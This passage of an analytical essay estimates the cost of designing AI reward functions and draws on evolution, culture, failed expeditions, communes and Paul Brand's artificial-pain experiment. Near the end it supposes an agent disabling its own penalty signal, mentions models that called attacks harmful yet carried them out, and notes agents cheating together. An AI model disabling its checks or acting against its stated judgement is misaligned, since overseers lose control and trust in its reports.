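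$$5.2 \times 10^{7} \;\times\; 2 \times 10^{15} \;\times\; 3.15 \times 10^{7} \;\approx\; 3.3 \times 10^{30}$$

operations. This is an upper limit. It assumes that every chip is installed and runs at its rated peak, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from the specification.

Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, for example, and much of its selection pressure goes into the contest between immune systems and parasites. They were unsure how much computing this would save, but thought the requirement might fall by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵. The table applies those savings to Cotra's figure.

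| Task | Operations | Time on all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat animal evolution with no savings | 10⁴¹ | 30 billion years |
| Save a factor of 10⁵ | 10³⁶ | 300,000 years |
| Save a factor of 10¹⁰ | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Save a factor of 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 5 seconds on a single H100 |

So nobody can yet say whether repeating evolution is infeasible or easy. Without ways to reduce the computation, it is out of reach today. If the chip stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, one year's computing would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 25 years. But Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1 percent of world output, so growth at that pace would soon require a very different economy. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky concluded on his blog, Cold Takes, that computing on this scale would probably become affordable this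 century if AI models kept growing and getting more efficient at the rates Cotra had estimated.

A rerun of evolution might also fail. Intelligent observers can exist only where evolution has produced them, so its success on Earth doesn't show that it would usually succeed. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that human-level intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. This worry seems less serious for drives such as hunger and fear, which are widespread among animals with brains, than for guilt or the wish to be admired, if only one lineage developed those in their human form.

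### Why a reward function could cost much less

An engineer who wants only a motivational system doesn't need to repeat all of evolution's work. Natural selection also had to produce bodies, senses and the learning algorithm, while the engineer can start with a working learner and search over its reward function. That function is also small. Byrnes guesses that the innate human reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, which comes to roughly half a megabyte, or 4 million bits.

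Each test also takes little computation compared with evolution. Suppose an engineer has to simulate one person to the age of 30 to test a candidate reward function. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so with the simple model it needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 9.5 × 10²² over 30 years. The world's AI chips could simulate about 35 million such lives in a year. Each simulated life gives only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit, so finding 4 million bits by such tests alone would take at least 4 million lives, or about six weeks of all the world's chips.

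Real searches would need far more lives than this, because most tests would give much less than a bit of information. But designers would not have to find every bit by testing. They already know that injury is bad for a body, and they can use what neuroscientists have learned about the hypothalamus. Byrnes argues that they can also work out why a failed agent failed.

The experiment would need more computation if the learner resembled today's AI models. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the world's chips could do only about 6,600 such runs in a year. An experimenter could avoid most of that computation by pretraining one model and repeating only the last stage of training with each candidate reward. But the model would keep whatever motives it had absorbed from human text, so the experiment would no longer show that a machine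 can do without them.

These figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the agents' world. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, evolution already had the real world, and accurately simulating its physics would take far more computation than simulating the brains. They think an artificial setting could work better for evolving intelligence, because designers could reward abstract reasoning directly. That seems right for reasoning, but an experimenter can't select for loyalty or fairness in a world of puzzles. The agents would need companions who could be cheated, helped and hurt, and who would notice how they were treated. Simulating each companion would take about as much computation as simulating the agent being tested, and the companions' reactions would have to be realistic for the test to mean anything.

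### How fast culture gathers information

Culture has also shaped human motives slowly, though it seems to work much faster than genetic selection. Pope (2023) estimated how much faster in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues against the expectation that AI will suddenly leap ahead as people did after a long period of slow evolution. He pointed out that almost everything other animals learn dies with them, so only genetic changes reach the next generation, while human culture passes on some of what people learn.

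His calculation takes a brain to make two learning updates a second and a generation to last 20 years:

$$2 \times 20 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.26 \times 10^{9}$$

Each person therefore makes about 1.26 billion updates in a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what they learn enters shared knowledge, about 126,000 updates remain, while natural selection takes one step in the same period. Pope rounded this to 100,000 times faster than evolution. He called his assumptions conservative, since one update in a brain probably gathers information better than one step of evolution.

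The comparison depends on counting a generation of evolution as one update. But a generation contains many births and deaths, and sexual reproduction lets selection act on many genes at once. The physicist David MacKay showed that, in a simple model, such a population can gain up to about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of its genome in bits. With Graur's maximum of 194 megabytes of working DNA, that comes to about 39,000 bits. If one brain update adds one bit, culture would be only about three times faster. Real populations probably don't come near MacKay's limit, so culture is very likely faster than genes, but the factor of 100,000 has not been measured.

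Pope's figure also covers everything people learn, including where the well is and how to thatch a roof, and he used it to explain the growth of human abilities. It doesn't show how quickly a culture can find good motives. Gathering information quickly is also different from testing it quickly. The *Backstop* essay contrasts farming with traditional medicine. Farmers see each year whether a crop has failed, and their traditional methods are fairly good. Traditional healers have to judge remedies for illnesses that often go away by themselves, and hardly any of their methods work, apart from simple treatments such as setting broken bones. Motives look more like medicine than farming. A family that teaches its children to distrust strangers may not find out for 30 years whether this helped them, and even then many other things could have caused the result.

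If Pope is right about why culture was so powerful, an artificial agent starts with an advantage because it doesn't die after 20 years and can copy everything it has learned into its successors, not just one part in 10,000.

### Starting again without a tradition

People have occasionally had to manage without accumulated cultural knowledge. "The Cultural Niche" (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes one such case. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from England with two ships to look for a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, where the Inuit had lived for at least 700 years. Franklin's men had two winters to learn how to live there, but the whole expedition died of hunger and disease. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen also stopped at the island for two winters. He befriended the Inuit, learned from them how to make skin clothes, hunt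 seals and drive dogs, and went on to complete the route.

Boyd and his colleagues conclude that intelligence is not enough to live in such a place. Franklin had more than a hundred men, many of them ill, and the island might not have fed them all whatever they knew. Still, given Amundsen's success, the most natural explanation for their failure is that they lacked local knowledge. This is evidence about skills rather than motives, because the men wanted food and warmth as much as the Inuit did.

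Another expedition, which Henrich discusses in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), bears more directly on drives. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made cakes from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers began to gather and eat it too. They ate a great deal but grew weaker every day. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that reduced the enzyme. Near the end, Wills wrote in his journal that nardoo satisfied his appetite completely and that starving on it was not very unpleasant, apart from the weakness. He and Burke died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

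Wills's hunger had always been a reliable guide to whether he was getting enough food, but it was no guide in this new place. A local custom made up for the failure of this innate drive, though the people who followed the custom probably did not know about the enzyme. An artificial agent with a simple reward for a full stomach would have made the same mistake as Wills, and so would one with a perfect copy of human hunger.

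The evidence from songbirds is more hopeful. In a 2009 *Nature* paper, Olga Fehér, Ofer Tchernichovski and colleagues studied how zebra finches restart a song tradition. A male that grows up without hearing an adult sing develops an irregular song. The researchers used such males to teach young birds, then used those birds to teach others. In some lineages, each tutor lived with one pupil in a soundproof box, and one group founded by an isolated bird lived as a colony. The pupils copied their tutors but changed certain features, and each generation changed them in the same direction. Within three or four generations, the birds sang much like wild finches.

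No bird in the experiment had heard a wild song, so something innate must have set the direction of change. Inborn preferences evidently alter the song that a young finch tries to match. This bears on motives because the birds' targets changed as well as their skill in singing. It also shows that part of a lost tradition can come back quickly if the drives behind it survive. But no single bird brought it back, because each made a small correction and then kept its song for life. Further correction was possible only when a new bird started learning.

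An artificial agent could get around this limit more easily than a finch. Engineers can train each new copy on the output of the last as often as they like, so three generations could pass in a week. But they can't reproduce the inborn preference that pointed all the changes in the experiment the right way, and without it, copying errors would pile up.

The best evidence on motives comes from attempts to set up planned societies. In 2003, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared 83 nineteenth-century American communes, some religious and some secular. A commune lasts only while its members keep working for each other, so its survival is a rough measure of whether they still want to. The religious communes lasted longer than the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods or private property, also tended to outlast less demanding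 ones, but strict rules made no such difference among the secular communes.

One Indiana village housed first a religious community and then a secular one. The Harmony Society, a group of German Pietists, built the village and lived there for ten years. In 1825 they sold it to Robert Owen, a Welsh manufacturer who believed that good surroundings would make people good. Owen's community, New Harmony, divided work and property according to a rational plan and broke up in about two years. The Harmonists moved to Pennsylvania, where their society lasted until 1905, even though its members had adopted celibacy.

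The Harmonists, like Owen's community, had a single founder, George Rapp, who set their rules, so comparing the two doesn't show that a single thinker can't invent motives or that only an old tradition can supply them. But Rapp could draw on a Christian tradition that his followers already believed in when they joined, while Owen had to recruit more or less anyone who turned up. Sosis and Bressler's data show which communes lasted but not why, and religious groups may have attracted more committed people. I think the evidence suggests that new rules take hold much more easily when they serve ends that people already have. It is weaker evidence about whether an engineer could write such ends, since no founder of a commune could change what his members found rewarding.

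### Paul Brand's artificial pain

Paul Brand's team tried to build a missing piece of the human motivational system at the leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana. They developed warning gloves and socks to replace the sense of pain that his patients had lost to leprosy. Brand describes the work in *The Gift of Pain*, his 1993 memoir with Philip Yancey.

Brand's team worked with engineers from Louisiana State University. The pressure sensors were expensive and kept breaking, and it was hard to set the level at which they should respond, because a pressure that does no harm once can cause an ulcer after several thousand steps. Inflamed skin becomes more sensitive, so a person who feels pain starts to limp before the wound opens, but a sensor with a fixed threshold can't adjust in this way.

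The warnings were the bigger problem. At first the warning was a sound in a hearing aid, but patients who heard it while turning a stiff screw often finished turning it. Flashing lights worked no better. The volunteers understood exactly what the signal meant and had seen what happened to people who ignored such injuries, but knowing that a hand was in danger did not make them stop.

The engineers then decided that the signal had to hurt. Leprosy usually spares the warmer parts of the body, so the team taped a coil under the patient's arm, where it gave a harmless but painful electric shock whenever the pressure on the hand was too high. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed resented the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule and did not take them as a warning about the hand. Brand thought this was natural, since the shock came from the armpit.

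Brand gave up hope in the hospital workshop while watching a conscientious volunteer called Charles repair a motorcycle. A rusted bolt would not move, and when Charles pulled harder on the wrench, the coil shocked him. He thought for a moment, reached under his arm and disconnected a wire, then forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. Brand abandoned the project, which had taken about five years and more than a million dollars.

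His team knew exactly which drive was missing, could study it in healthy people, and had patients who wanted the work to succeed. They had to add only that drive to a mind in which all the others were sound, and they still failed. This strongly suggests that motivation is not easy to supply, even when one knows what it is for.

The team failed partly, though, because it could deliver a shock to a patient's armpit but couldn't change the circuits in his brain that decide what he wants. The shock became one more unpleasant thing to avoid when he planned what to do, and he could avoid it by pulling out a wire. The engineers of an artificial agent can write the signal into the learning process, so a robot would come to avoid what damages its hand, much as a child does. But an agent clever enough to find a way to disable the signal could still do so. Charles disconnected the coil to get on with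 a repair, not to harm himself, and an agent that disabled its own penalty for a similar reason could look just as reasonable at the time.

### Where designers have the advantage

In "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), a paper about enhancing human bodies and minds, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg propose that anyone who wants to improve on evolution should first ask why, if the change is beneficial, humans have not already evolved it. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

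The trade-offs have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and one that used more would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but it might be worth having now that food is plentiful. Machines face very different trade-offs from any animal. A robot that can keep a backup of itself doesn't need to be as afraid of falling as a monkey does, and it may not need to be impatient, since it will not grow old.

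People also want a machine to have different motives from those evolution selected for. Selection favoured whatever spread genes, including jealousy, revenge and a preference for one's own group. A designer who wants a machine to be fair to strangers has a good reason to leave these out.

Finally, evolution may have been unable to reach some better designs, because it proceeds by small steps, each of which must do no harm. The appendix, for example, may have lasted because a slightly smaller one is more likely to become blocked and infected. An engineer can skip the intermediate steps and rewrite a whole reward function at once.

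All three answers apply to artificial motives, so a machine's designer has better prospects than a doctor who tampers with a human being. The doctor could also damage a working system, which the machine doesn't yet have. But Bostrom and Sandberg's test only identifies where there is room for improvement. Brand could have passed it easily, because his patients had lost their sense of pain to disease rather than evolution, yet he still couldn't build a replacement.

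Speed is the other advantage. "One mind" means something different for software, because an agent can run as thousands of copies that share what they find. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents showed that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Their combined working time was 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years.

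Copying undermines the claim that one mind can't run many tests in a short time. An agent could run its own outer loop by giving each of 10,000 copies a slightly different set of drives, letting them all live through the same events, and keeping the drives that did best. It would still need a standard of success to choose the winners, and the regress in choosing ends shows that it can't get one from reasoning alone. If its makers supplied the standard, or if it already had ends it wanted to refine, the copies could do in days what took animals many generations.

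### Checking a proof and checking a motive

A computer checked the Navier–Stokes agents' proof line by line, and a search for motives has no comparable check. One valid proof was enough, no matter how many of the 10,000 agents had gone wrong along the way, and its validity doesn't depend on place or time. Each agent could also tell quickly whether an intermediate step held, and build on it if it did.

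Nobody can check a motive like this. Someone can read a reward function and confirm that it penalises damage to the hand, but what matters is how an agent with that reward behaves over a whole life, in situations that its designer didn't think of. The only general method is to watch many lives. Suppose a set of drives leads to disaster in a fraction $p$ of lives. The chance that $N$ test lives all go well is $(1-p)^N$, and to push this below 5 percent, one needs

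$$N \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a fault that appears in one life out of 10,000, that means about 30,000 test lives without a failure. Computing power would be sufficient, since on the assumptions used above, all the world's AI chips together could run 30,000 lives of 30 years each in under eight hours.

A failure could be hard to recognise. Nobody could miss that Franklin's men starved or that Owen's commune broke up, but an agent may be disloyal for years without visible effect if loyalty never requires a sacrifice. Its own report is not much help either. Most of the models in the study of Claude Mythos 5 called an attack harmful when asked and then often carried it out. Some faults may also appear only when agents work together. Cheating mostly did among Vaid's agents, so testing a thousand of them one at a time would have given quite the wrong idea of how a thousand behave together.

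Copies make this problem worse in one respect. Running ten thousand copies of an agent in ten thousand situations is a good way to test its drives, but the copies judge the result poorly because they all share those drives. If the agent has come to think that flattery is a form of kindness, every copy will count flattery as a success. The copies that looked for a proof avoided this weakness because a computer checked their work independently of their opinions.

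Test lives also show only how a motivational system performs in the kind of world where the tests take place. A taste for sweetness served human ancestors well for millions of years, over far more lives than any laboratory is likely to simulate, but it became a serious danger to health within a few generations of sugar becoming cheap. More tests in the old world would not have revealed the danger, because cheap sugar did not yet exist.
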